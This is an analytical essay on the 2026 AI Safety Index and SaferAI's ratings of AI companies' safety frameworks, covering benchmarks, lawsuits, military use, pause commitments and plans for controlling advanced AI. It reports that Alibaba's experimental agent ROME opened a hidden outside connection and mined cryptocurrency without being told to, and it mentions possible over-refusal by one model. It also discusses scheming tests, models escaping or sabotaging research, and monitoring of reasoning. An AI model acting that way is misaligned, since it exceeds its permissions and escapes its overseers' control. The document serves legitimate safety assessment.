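Gemini's average of 0.77 in the AIR-Bench figure cannot be correct. Its scores in the four main categories are 0.81, 0.83, 0.82 and 0.85, and an average cannot be lower than all the scores it combines. A simple average would be 0.83. Mistral's 0.40 is also odd, since its four category scores average 0.33, though unusual weights could produce it.

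The Institute explains neither of Google DeepMind's figures. In 2025 it named the version of the leaderboard it used, but the 2026 sheets give only the date when staff copied the results. Stanford may not fix the entries. According to systems-analysis.ru's *HELM Benchmark*, the HELM project went into maintenance on 1 June 2026, and its staff plan no new evaluations for the official leaderboards. But Stanford AIMS has released answers to individual BBQ questions from the leaderboard, so the Institute should be able to check whether Gemini's replies were biased or merely unreadable.

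If Gemini 3.1 Pro had matched its predecessor's 0.96 on BBQ, Google DeepMind would lead xAI 0.89 to 0.87 on HELM Safety and, if both get a plain average, 0.83 to about 0.79 on AIR-Bench. They would still tie on TrustLLM, and xAI would keep its lead on the dashboard, which comes mostly from the virology test. The two companies are also close in a separate preliminary rating, EuroSafeAI's *Research Output*, which gives Gemini 3.1 Pro 73 and Grok 4.20 71.

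The models score about the same even with the corrected figures, so the difference in grades must have another cause. That cause is fairly clear from the reviewers' comments, where they criticised xAI for the reported mass production of child sexual abuse material and for "Grok being used to nudify people including minors".

The Future of Life Institute relies on press reports for its account of Grok's sexualised images. In early January 2026, Grok produced about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudified" images an hour on X over one 24-hour period. Researchers estimated that it made some 3 million sexualised images in under two weeks, including about 23,000 of children. These are outside estimates, but the images were public and could be counted. Three teenagers have since brought a class action alleging that Grok's image generator turned photographs of them into abuse material. No court had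 ruled on that claim when the Institute stopped collecting evidence.

xAI's response probably made matters worse. On 4 January the company warned that users who made illegal content would face consequences. On 15 January it said it had stopped the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Journalists then found that the separate Grok app could still make such images, which people could post on X.

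All four suites test what a model writes, so none of them would have detected this. The closest result to a warning is in AIR-Bench, where Grok 4.3's weakest category is content safety, which includes written requests about child sexual abuse material. It scored 0.70 in that category, lower than every other company's model except Mistral's.

The grading scale allows the F, which is for widespread failures with minimal or ineffective safeguards. A company gets a C if its failures are occasional and it mostly controls serious harms. Reviewers were right to give more weight to millions of reported images than to a tie on text benchmarks. But the F does not mean that Grok answers written questions much less safely than Gemini.

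### Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Meta

Z.ai has the best AIR-Bench score, 0.94 against Anthropic's 0.86, but got a C- while Anthropic got a B-. Z.ai's model, GLM 5.1, scored 0.46 on XSTest, the lowest of the eight models, which might mean that it refuses many harmless requests. That would raise its AIR-Bench score. However, its caution appears to be inconsistent more than excessive. It also had the lowest score on SimpleSafetyTests, 0.81, where a model that refused everything would have done well, and it answered 98.4% of the hazardous virology questions.

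The improvement is also sudden. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025), a smaller Z.ai model scored 0.55 on AIR-Bench. Over the same period, Grok's score rose from 0.40 to 0.77 and DeepSeek's from 0.48 to 0.78, while Claude's fell from 0.90 to 0.86. Each company's earlier and later scores come from different models, so the changes could reflect better training, a different choice of model, or both.

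Alibaba Cloud's grade is harder to explain than Z.ai's. Alibaba Cloud beats Anthropic on HELM Safety, ties with it on AIR-Bench and trails it by 0.02 on TrustLLM. Reviewers called its benchmark results "stronger than expected" but gave it a C-.

The dashboard offers a partial explanation. Lower scores are safer, and Alibaba's average of 56.3 is far worse than Anthropic's 34.8. Alibaba's average is also flattering, because it covers only five tests and leaves out Agent Red Teaming, on which xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all scored above 90. On the same five tests, DeepSeek averages 54.1, safer than Alibaba. Privacy may also have counted against Alibaba.

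Meta's grade involves no benchmark results. In the previous edition, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.91 on HELM Safety and 0.71 on AIR-Bench, but neither leaderboard had results for Muse Spark when staff collected them in May 2026. The Institute has no stated rule for missing results, so reviewers had to decide whether to ignore the gap or hold it against the company. Their written comments on Meta concern its record with children.

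### Lawsuits, a verdict and other incidents

The incidents indicator includes undisputed events, claims made in lawsuits, and a few cases in which the company was the victim. The Institute usually notes which is which and includes the companies' denials, but reviewers can still come away from a long entry with only a general impression.

OpenAI has the longest list of incidents. Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT contributed to their 16-year-old son's suicide, and that OpenAI had deliberately removed safety protections in the months before he died. Another couple allege that the chatbot told their 19-year-old son it was safe to combine two drugs, and that he died of the resulting overdose. OpenAI replied to the second couple's allegations that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care and that the company has since replaced the version he used. Reviewers cited the Raine case and described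 it as an allegation.

Other entries concern violence against third parties. Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation into whether ChatGPT helped a gunman prepare for a shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI denies responsibility and says the chatbot gave facts that were widely available online.

OpenAI banned an 18-year-old's account eight months before the user killed eight people in a shooting at Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Twelve employees had reportedly flagged the user's conversations and recommended telling the police, but the company did not. It first defended that decision. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised and promised to make referrals to the police easier. This case is better evidence about OpenAI's conduct than the suits are, because the company accepts much of what happened.

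For Google DeepMind, the main entries are also claims about suicides. Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, a separate company founded by former Google employees, over the death of her 14-year-old son. She argued that Google had helped create Character.AI's product by contributing money, staff and technology. The parties settled that case and four others in 2026, so there is no finding about who was responsible.

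In a newer suit over Google's own chatbot, Joel Gavalas alleges that Gemini drew his adult son into a romantic relationship and drove him to take his own life. Google says Gemini told the man many times that it was an AI and referred him to a crisis line. Reviewers mentioned the Character.AI cases as a mark against Google DeepMind, though Google's link to that product is disputed.

A New Mexico jury found Meta liable for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms and for endangering children, and ordered it to pay $375 million. One reviewer cited the verdict when calling Meta "notorious for kids' safety issues".

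But this finding, the strongest legal one in the domain, may be weak evidence about AI, because it concerns Meta's platforms and Meta had asked the judge to keep AI chatbots out of the trial. In a separate and unproven claim about Meta's AI, New Mexico's attorney general alleges in court filings that Mark Zuckerberg personally approved letting minors use chatbot companions for romantic and sexual conversations, despite warnings from his staff. Meta calls that account inaccurate and selective.

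The entries for the lower-ranked companies are thinner. Security researchers found a publicly accessible DeepSeek database with more than a million records, including users' conversations. A Chinese government agency cited Z.ai's chatbot for collecting more data than users had authorised. Mistral's entry describes hackers stealing its source code, which may reflect poor security but mainly harmed Mistral.

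Alibaba's incident hurt nobody outside the company. During training, an experimental agent called ROME opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted processing power to mine cryptocurrency, though nobody had told it to do either. The company's firewall detected the activity before its researchers did.

Alibaba's entry also appears to contain a clerical error. It attributes to the company a survey answer describing emergency drills, a duty roster and the ability to withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours, but Alibaba did not return the survey. The answer probably belongs to Z.ai, which returned the survey and whose incident response the Institute praises elsewhere. If reviewers relied on the entry, they gave Alibaba credit for another company's preparations.

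An incident reaches this list only if a journalist, a plaintiff or the company makes it public, which favours companies that get little press coverage. One reviewer called the domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". The Institute concedes that the domain understates harm. It says that tests also miss psychosis associated with chatbots and the concentration of power, and it advises treating benchmark performance as a floor.

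### Military work and the Minab strike

The military indicator covers what a company supplies to armed forces and what limits it sets. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta relaxed their restrictions on military use. In January 2024, OpenAI removed "military and warfare" from its list of banned uses. In February 2025, Google dropped its promise not to build weapons. Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and is developing battlefield headsets with the arms maker Anduril. xAI and Mistral also sought defence work, which provides 10% to 15% of Mistral's revenue.

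American officials accuse the three Chinese companies of helping China's military. Alibaba and Z.ai deny it, and DeepSeek has not responded. The Institute says in a note to reviewers that some of these claims rest on reports it could not verify.

Reviewers concentrated on Anthropic, whose record is unusually mixed. Anthropic began supplying its models to American defence and intelligence agencies in November 2024 through Palantir, a data company. In February 2026 it refused a Pentagon demand to allow any lawful use of its models, insisting on excluding mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered commanders to remove its products. Anthropic sued. OpenAI announced its own deal for classified networks two days after Anthropic's refusal, and added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance after a public outcry.

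On 28 February 2026, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and killed between 175 and 180 people, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. Reporting by the Washington Post suggested that Claude, used within a Palantir targeting system, may have been involved in selecting the school. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied this, and the American military was still investigating when the Institute stopped collecting evidence in June.

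Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the military had used the system. He added that such a use "doesn't even violate our red lines", because a human made the final decision. Sabina Nong, who led the Institute's evidence-gathering, told Krishan that this was the flaw in Anthropic's policy (*The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, 2026). Its limits apply to kinds of use, not results, so a mistaken strike on a school can fall within them.

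Nong's objection holds whether or not Claude chose the target, so it is stronger than an objection based on the reported link. It would apply even more to companies with fewer limits, but the panel's comments single out Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", while also crediting its limit on domestic surveillance. The Institute's summary also carelessly presents the phrase "without ideological constraints" as xAI's own commitment, whereas the grading sheet attributes it to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth.

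eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) makes the sensible point that the panel was judging a change in policy, and that military use alone does not make a model unsafe. A company might sell a reliable model to an army that uses it badly. Whatever the criticism cost Anthropic, its B- was still the best grade in the domain.

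## Catastrophic risk in the index: testing, safety frameworks and plans for control

Half of the Index's overall grade comes from three domains about possible future disasters. Risk Assessment covers the tests a company has run on its current models. Safety Frameworks covers its written policy for dangerous models, and Existential Safety covers its plans and research for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Companies do best on written policy. With letter grades converted to numbers, the nine companies average 1.2 for Safety Frameworks, 1.0 for Risk Assessment and 0.4 for Existential Safety.

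### Tests that companies have run

Most of the evidence for Risk Assessment comes from system cards, the reports that companies publish about a new model. Three of the six indicators concern a company's own testing: whether it tests for dangerous abilities, how hard it tries to bring those abilities out, and whether it runs human uplift trials, which compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model's help. The other three concern outsiders: independent review of the company's tests, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who report flaws.

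A model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to fulfil it. To find out what a model can do, testers therefore often use a version that has not been trained to refuse, and give it tools and many attempts.

The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers a scale on which an A requires comprehensive tests and independent review, a C means partial tests with little outside input, and an F means no credible assessment. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. The other four companies got an F.

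The system cards show how companies turn test results into decisions. Nine biology experts and two chemistry experts tested Claude Opus 4.7 for Anthropic and found it strong at drawing together published research but weak at tasks that needed a new approach. Anthropic kept stronger safeguards in place because it could not confidently rule out that the model would help with known types of weapon. It judged that the model could not help create new types. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High", one step below "Critical", for both biological and cyber risks. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3.1 Pro had crossed its early-warning line for cyberattacks but not the critical level above it. Meta found that Muse Spark reached its high-risk level for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards were applied, and released the model after concluding that they had reduced the risk enough.

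These decisions involve a good deal of judgement. For example, Anthropic's conclusion that Opus 4.7 cannot automate AI research rests partly on impressions that its Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the company's safety policy, formed by talking to staff and watching how they work. Nobody outside the company can check this evidence, though it may well be the best available.

Reviewers put OpenAI slightly ahead because it tested for more kinds of risk and used more outside testers. Those testers included Apollo Research, SecureBio and government institutes in Britain and the United States. The only outside tester listed for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 is the UK AI Security Institute. One reviewer credited Anthropic with strong tests for scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from its developers. Another found "gaping holes" in xAI's testing, including a lack of results on whether its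 model could speed up AI research.

Even the leading companies left two of the six indicators blank. No company reported an uplift trial for the model in the Index, although Anthropic had run two for its previous model, Opus 4.6. No company had commissioned an independent review of its tests, so none could meet the standard for an A. Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028, but the auditor will check whether a company has met its legal duties on safety frameworks, a narrower question than whether its tests are good.

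Outside testing is also not fully independent. OpenAI offers to pay its testers, though some decline, and it has the final say on what its system card reports about their findings. OpenAI also told the Institute that its staff were already using the model widely before outside testers finished. If a model were going to sabotage research or escape from the company's systems, it could have done so before the testing was complete.

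The Future of Life Institute calls OpenAI the only company to disclose this timing, but according to the institute's own grading sheets, Meta's outside tests finished before wide internal use. The institute also praises Meta for rewarding people who report flaws linked to catastrophic risk, while according to the sheets, Meta rewards only reports of privacy and security flaws. Neither error would change the ranking, but both concern facts that reviewers were supposed to grade.

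### Which dangers count

One reviewer objected to the choice of tests, complaining of an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" and no discussion of how companies choose the risks. The reviewer called the prevailing focus "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)", presumably referring to deaths of chatbot users, since no one has yet died in the kind of disaster the tests cover.

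This criticism applies to the Index as well as the companies. The Future of Life Institute lists biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself, and deception as priorities for testing. Companies earn credit in this domain for testing for these, but no obvious credit for carefully testing whether a chatbot makes a suicidal user worse. Current Harms covers what happens after release, but the Index has no indicator devoted to whether a company looked for this danger beforehand.

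The usual definitions of catastrophe also exclude such deaths. In the framework it wrote to comply with the law, Anthropic counts harm as large-scale if a single incident kills more than 50 people or costs $1 billion. xAI sets its threshold at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion, and OpenAI at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars. If a chatbot contributed to 500 suicides in 500 separate conversations, no single incident would reach Anthropic's threshold.

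Other reviewers worried more about future systems. Several said that Anthropic and OpenAI were hurrying towards recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds a better one, and could permanently lose control of their systems. It makes sense to treat this danger separately from harm to individual users, because a company can change a chatbot after the first deaths but may be unable to fix a system that has escaped its control.

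A company can test for both present harm and catastrophic risk. The case for a wider list is strongest for tests before release, because companies know that distressed people will use their chatbots. A company that never checked for a foreseeable danger has failed at risk assessment, however large or small the resulting harm. But the same deaths should not lose a company marks in both Risk Assessment and Current Harms.

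The Future of Life Institute also links the narrow definition to safety-washing. A company can use its test results to market a product as safer than rival products even when they differ only slightly on the largest risks.

### What the written frameworks contain

In the Safety Frameworks domain, reviewers grade the policies under four headings taken from SaferAI: risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. A B requires defined thresholds and oversight, with only minor gaps. A C is for a basic framework without clear thresholds or detail on governance, and an F is for no credible framework.

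Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published safety frameworks. Reviewers judged Anthropic's the most detailed and gave it a B-. It now consists of two documents, the Responsible Scaling Policy and the Frontier Compliance Framework, which also covers cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. Reviewers also liked its provisions for outside checks, though these are limited. About once a year, a third party reviews whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether the results were safe. Outsiders must review the substance of a risk report only if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

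It is often unclear who could stop a release:

- **OpenAI** (C+) has a Safety Advisory Group that makes recommendations, but the company's leaders can reject them. A board committee can then reverse the leaders' decision.
- **Google DeepMind** (C) refers to "the appropriate governance function" without naming who decides.
- **Meta** (C-) gives the decision to its Chief AI Officer, and its framework does not give the board the power to block a release.
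- **xAI** (D) names no decision-maker and allows that the benefits of releasing a model may outweigh a bad test result.

Most thresholds are also described without numbers, which leaves companies room to argue that a model has not crossed them. xAI sets some numerical limits but does not tie them to particular safeguards, and a reviewer called its thresholds "effectively non-binding". Google DeepMind matches each critical threshold to a security level from a scale developed by RAND, a research organisation, but describes the thresholds in words. Neither company has written a complete if-then rule, which needs both a clear threshold and a clear response.

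Reviewers were slightly generous with some of the lowest grades. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no published safety framework, which should mean an F on the Institute's scale, but reviewers gave both a D- because they have dedicated safety teams. DeepSeek and Mistral each got an F.

Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises open models such as its own, even though the businesses that use them can add whatever safety controls they need. That is a fair point about safeguards on a finished product, but it does not explain why Mistral has not published the safety framework it promised when it signed the Seoul commitments. A company can publish its thresholds whether its models are open or closed, and it has more reason to test an open model before release because it cannot take the weights back afterwards.

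### Why Existential Safety grades sit near the bottom

Existential Safety has four indicators. Reviewers look at a company's strategy for controlling highly capable AI, how it monitors the models its own staff use, what safety research it publishes, and how it supports outside researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F.

The companies differ a lot on research. The Future of Life Institute extended a list kept by Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch and counted publications relevant to extreme risks from 2023 to May 2026:

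| Company | Publications |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 40 |
| OpenAI | 28 |
| Meta | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 4 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Mistral | 0 |

The leading three companies also support outside work. OpenAI committed $7.5 million to a fund for alignment research created by the UK AI Security Institute, and Google DeepMind's own fund gives out $5 million to $15 million a year. The same three have published at least some plans for internal monitoring, while most of the others have published none.

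On strategy, however, the companies look much alike. Staff found no explicit plan at any of the nine for keeping highly capable AI under control, and no company had quantified the risk that its controls would fail. This limits their grades, because even a C requires a basic strategy, while a B requires a plan likely to prevent catastrophe and an A requires safeguards with measurable limits. Reviewers gave the top three more than an F only because of their research and their support for outsiders. The Institute's summary gives C- as the upper limit in this domain, but no company got more than a D+.

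Some reviewers also doubted that the research would lead to a workable plan. Much of it concerns interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. One reviewer objected that "detection is not prevention", since finding a dangerous goal in a model does not remove it. Another approach monitors the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but reviewers questioned whether this text shows how the model reaches its decisions. A reviewer called Anthropic's plan for reducing the risk "sensible but entirely inadequate".

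The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) had almost the same results, with three Ds and five Fs. According to Axios' *AI firms flunk existential risk planning, new report finds* (2025), Anthropic's D meant that the company had no adequate strategy to prevent catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

The standard is not much use for comparing companies, because none of them comes close to meeting it. It separates three companies from the other six but barely distinguishes between companies within each group. Meta and Mistral both got an F, for example, although reviewers saw them differently. They welcomed Meta's new interest in loss of control, which it has added to its framework, and described Mistral's leaders as dismissive of the same risks.

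The grades can be defended as meant to show a failure that all the companies share. Cumming quotes Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, asking for proof that companies can cut the yearly risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, which he compares to the requirement for nuclear reactors. Russell says the companies instead admit that the risk could be one in ten or even one in three. If one in ten is right, they would need to make their systems ten million times safer to meet that standard. Grading on a curve would give an A to the company with the best plan even if that plan was inadequate, and readers would reasonably assume the plan was good.

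Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, blames competition for the shared failure. In *It's 'kind of jarring'*, Kulp (2025) quotes him saying that even well-meaning companies have an incentive to release products before their rivals. Tegmark wants a regulator that would require companies to convince experts that a model is safe before selling it. On this view, failing grades across companies are useful mainly to lawmakers, who can change the rules for every company at once.

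This is a good defence of the low grades, but it does not make them useful for ranking. Suppose a company cut its yearly risk from one in ten to one in a hundred. It would have removed nine tenths of the danger, but its risk would still be a million times higher than Russell's standard allows. Anyone choosing where to work or invest would want to know about that improvement, and a scale that gives the company an F both before and after would hide it. The Institute could keep its strict letter grades and still show such improvements by publishing the exact domain scores beside them.

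The strictness also depends on who sits on the panel. Axios notes that its members include several prominent researchers and advocates with serious concerns about advanced AI. Someone who considers loss of control unlikely would probably not demand the standard of proof applied to nuclear reactors, but could still agree that companies trying to build AI more capable than people should publish a plan for controlling it.

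### The retreat from pause commitments

The panel's harshest criticism in July 2026 was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their commitments to pause if a model became too dangerous. The Future of Life Institute sets out the old and new wording from each company's framework, and the four changes are quite different.

Anthropic made the clearest promise to pause development, and later retreated from it the most clearly. In 2023 it committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to meet its own safety requirements. In version 3.0 of its policy, from 2026, it promises to delay as needed only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". It also moved its stricter safeguards into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise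 to follow if other companies don't.

OpenAI originally promised to deploy only models whose risk, after safeguards, was medium or lower. Since April 2025 it has promised to pause development of any model that reaches its Critical level until suitable safeguards are in place. But it added that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection.

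Over three versions of its safety framework, Google DeepMind weakened and then dropped its commitment to pause. In the first, it wrote that "we would put on hold further deployment or development" if a model reached a critical level before suitable safeguards were ready. In the second, it wrote that its response "may involve" a pause. The third version, from September 2025, and the current one contain no commitment to pause, though Google DeepMind still requires an internal body to accept the remaining risk before an external release.

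Meta's earlier framework had the instruction "Stop" for models at its critical level and "Do not release" for those at its high level. In April 2026, Meta replaced these with "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations". Meta followed the new approach with Muse Spark, which it rated at the high level before safeguards and released with safeguards added.

Anthropic's reason is that catastrophic risk depends on what several developers do, so one company that adopts strict measures regardless of its rivals could increase it. If the most careful company stops, less careful ones may reach the most dangerous abilities first. OpenAI's exception follows similar logic, but OpenAI may relax its safeguards only if it says so publicly, the overall risk of severe harm does not rise, and its own safeguards remain stronger than the other developer's. The Institute reports no explanation from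 Google DeepMind or Meta, which is odd given how strongly it criticises the changes.

Anthropic's argument has some force, because a promise that a company would never keep is worth little, and replacing it with a weaker one may be more honest. But if several companies reason the same way, each can point to the others as its reason to continue, and none stops even if all would prefer to. Anthropic also decides for itself whether it has a significant lead. Its promise applies least when the race is close, which is when companies are most likely to cut corners.

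Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of a joint pause by several leading companies, including Chinese ones, on terms that outsiders could verify. Google DeepMind's chief executive has also said he would support a pause. A joint pause would address the worry about stopping alone, but the Future of Life Institute notes that the proposals don't specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

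All four companies also signed the Seoul commitments, in which they promised to hold back dangerous models regardless of what competitors do. Under Information Sharing, reviewers can still give the companies credit for signing.

One reviewer said that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The grades barely reflect this. Here is how the four companies' grades changed between December 2025 and July 2026:

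| Company | Risk Assessment | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B to C+ | C+ to B- | D to D+ | 2.67 to 2.66 |
| OpenAI | B to C+ | C+ (no change) | D to D+ | 2.31 to 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ (no change) | C+ to C | D (no change) | 2.08 to 2.01 |
| Meta | D to D+ | D+ to C- | F (no change) | 1.10 to 1.32 |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already changed their wording before the December edition. Only Anthropic and Meta weakened their promises between the two editions, and both received higher grades for Safety Frameworks. Anthropic's grade for Existential Safety also rose.

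The most likely explanation is that the frameworks improved in other ways. As new laws in America and Europe took effect, companies published longer documents with more detail on risks and responsibilities, and reviewers gave credit for this under all four headings. No indicator specifically covers pause commitments. Staff put the comparison of old and new wording in the sheets for Existential Safety, where grades were already close to the bottom. Without the retreat, Anthropic might have earned a B or better for its framework, but there is no way to tell from the published grades. The panel also lost two members and gained one between editions, so changes of a third of a letter may mean very little.

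Even a severe penalty would have had a limited effect on the overall result. Suppose that every reviewer had taken a full letter off Anthropic's grades for both Safety Frameworks and Existential Safety. With six equal domains, its overall score would have been

2.66 − (1 + 1) / 6 = 2.33,

which is still above OpenAI's 2.28. Anthropic could have lost a full letter in both domains over its pause commitment and still come first.

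## SaferAI's ratings of written risk-management commitments

SaferAI gives a separate mark for pause commitments, which have no indicator of their own in the Index. It can go into this much detail because it rates only the text of companies' safety frameworks, not model tests, lawsuits or published research. It also leaves out present harm, because the frameworks are plans for catastrophic risk.

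Stelling and colleagues rated twelve companies, including several that the Index leaves out, such as Amazon, Microsoft and NVIDIA. They marked each company on 65 criteria and published their reasoning for all 780 marks, along with any relevant quotations and ways to improve. The explanations total more than 100,000 words, for frameworks that total just over 100 pages. The scores below come from the April 2026 version of their paper.

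### How 65 criteria become one percentage

Each of SaferAI's four dimensions counts for a quarter of the total score. The Future of Life Institute also uses the dimensions as headings in the Index.

| Dimension | Criteria | What SaferAI looks for in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 9 | Which dangers the company covers, how it would find new ones, and how each could lead to harm |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 15 | How much risk the company accepts, and which thresholds trigger safeguards or a pause |
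| Risk treatment | 21 | Security, safeguards against misuse, measures against loss of control, and checks that they still work |
| Risk governance | 20 | Who decides, who can object, who audits, and how staff can report problems |

Within each dimension, SaferAI sets weights according to how important it thinks each criterion is. The two heaviest are both in risk identification: how well a company covers the known risks, and whether it justifies leaving any out. Each is worth

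0.25 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 5%

of the total. The lightest criterion is a promise to let outside testers write up their findings without interference, worth about 0.2%. All twelve companies got 0% for it, and one that made the promise in full would gain less than a fifth of a point. That seems too little. Outside testing is much less useful if the company can edit the results.

SaferAI gives each criterion one of seven marks: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A company gets 0% if its framework has nothing on the subject and 10% for a bare mention. A mark of 50% means a reasonable account with important gaps, and 75% means only minor gaps. The marks are closer together at the ends of the scale because SaferAI thinks it takes more precision to tell no mention from a bare mention than to tell two middling answers apart. Only one of the 780 marks is 100%, which Anthropic got for committing to repeat its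 tests both at fixed intervals and whenever it had scaled up training by a set amount.

SaferAI mostly calculates scores by weighted averaging. The main exception is for goals that a company can reach in more than one way. For example, a company can get credit for its security measures either by describing and justifying them itself or by having outsiders verify them, and SaferAI counts whichever scores higher.

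### From Meta's wording to a score

Risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept, is a good example of how SaferAI calculates its ratings. SaferAI ideally wants companies to state a figure, such as less than a 1% chance per year of causing more than $500 million in damage. It uses three equally weighted criteria: whether the company describes the limit at least in words, whether it attaches probabilities, and whether it puts numbers on both probability and severity.

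In the framework that SaferAI rated, Meta lists six "catastrophic outcomes we must strive to prevent". One is widespread economic damage from fraud and scams. SaferAI gave Meta 75% on the first criterion because the list covers every type of risk in its framework, but wanted to know how much damage counts as widespread. Meta got 10% on the second for hoping to encourage research on quantifying risk, and 0% on the third. Its average was

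(75 + 10 + 0) / 3 = 28%.

That average makes up 80% of the score for setting a risk tolerance. The other 20% is for how the company chose its limit, including whether it consulted the public or regulators. Meta got nothing for that, which left it with

0.8 × 28 + 0.2 × 0 = 22%.

This was the highest score of the twelve. It makes up 35% of the risk analysis dimension, and the rest is for turning the limit into thresholds and safeguards, where Meta scored 29%. Its score for the dimension was therefore

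0.35 × 22 + 0.65 × 29 = 27%,

which contributed about 7 points to its overall 21%.

Some of these marks are hard to defend. A hope that others will do research doesn't show how much risk Meta accepts, so even 10% was generous. OpenAI also got 10% on the second criterion, for defining severe harm partly in numbers, while xAI got 0% even though its limit for misuse is just as numerical. Giving xAI the same 10% would add only about 0.2 points to its total, but the difference shows how much a seemingly mechanical score depends on judgement.

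Meta also rejects SaferAI's call for numerical thresholds. In its framework, Meta argues that current tests cannot support a fixed set of them for dangerous abilities, so it relies on expert deliberation. SaferAI gave it 0% for numerical thresholds and replied that Meta should publish the ones it works with now, even if they are cautious estimates. This reply is mostly fair, because Meta has to set thresholds somewhere and outsiders can notice if published ones change. But a company that picks a number with little evidence could score better than one that admits it doesn't know what the number should be.

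### Lower marks for "may"

SaferAI gives lower marks for phrases such as "we may consider" than for "we will". A safety framework should let outsiders know in advance what the company will do, and noncommittal wording makes that difficult. For example, in February 2025 xAI committed to having outside teams test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in an emergency. In the August 2025 version of its framework, xAI dropped the first commitment and wrote only that it "may notify" law enforcement. SaferAI lowered several of xAI's marks as a result.

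SaferAI is less consistent about pause commitments. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI all got 50%, the highest mark any company received. Meta had written that it would stop development if a model reached its critical threshold and the risk could not be reduced. xAI had written that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". SaferAI calls xAI's wording heavily hedged, which by its own rule should have put xAI below Meta. However, Meta lost marks because it had no plan for withdrawing a released model and because its threshold applied only if the model enabled an attack that existing tools did not.

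Companies have some good reasons to write "may". They don't yet know which safeguards will work on future models, and a rigid promise could commit them to a poor one. Breaking a firm promise can also lead to a fine under SB 53. But flexible wording is a problem if regulators and the public are supposed to hold the company to the text. Stelling and colleagues accept that such wording suits a framework meant to help a company learn, and they think current frameworks are better suited to learning than to accountability.

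### Twelve companies and the peer ceiling

Anthropic came first with 34%, one point ahead of OpenAI, and Cohere, a developer of models for businesses, came last with 8%:

| Company | Governance | Treatment | Analysis and evaluation | Identification | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
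| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% | 18% |
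| Peer ceiling | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% | 54% |

The scores often depend on how much detail a company gives. Amazon spent nearly three pages on how it protects its models from theft, including the encryption standards, and scored 74% on security measures. xAI wrote that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards" and scored 0%. xAI scored much higher on explaining how a disaster could happen, because it set out the steps by which someone might use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon.

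The peer ceiling is the score a company would get if it adopted, for each criterion, the best commitment made by any of the twelve companies. It is 54%, three times the median score. SaferAI takes this as a sign that companies could do much better by adopting commitments that already exist.

The evidence for this is strongest in governance, where the median score is 20% and the ceiling is 75%. G42 has a risk committee of senior managers, and NVIDIA commits to regular safety drills. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also scored highly. Banks and nuclear operators have long had similar arrangements, so a company that wanted better governance could copy most of it.

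The highest score for risk analysis is only 39%, partly because nobody has yet worked out how to do some of it. No company has set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as requiring that fewer than 1% of attempts to get round them succeed. Measures against loss of control are weaker still, with a median score of 6%. The Index uses different evidence but has a similar result, with no company getting above a D+ for Existential Safety.

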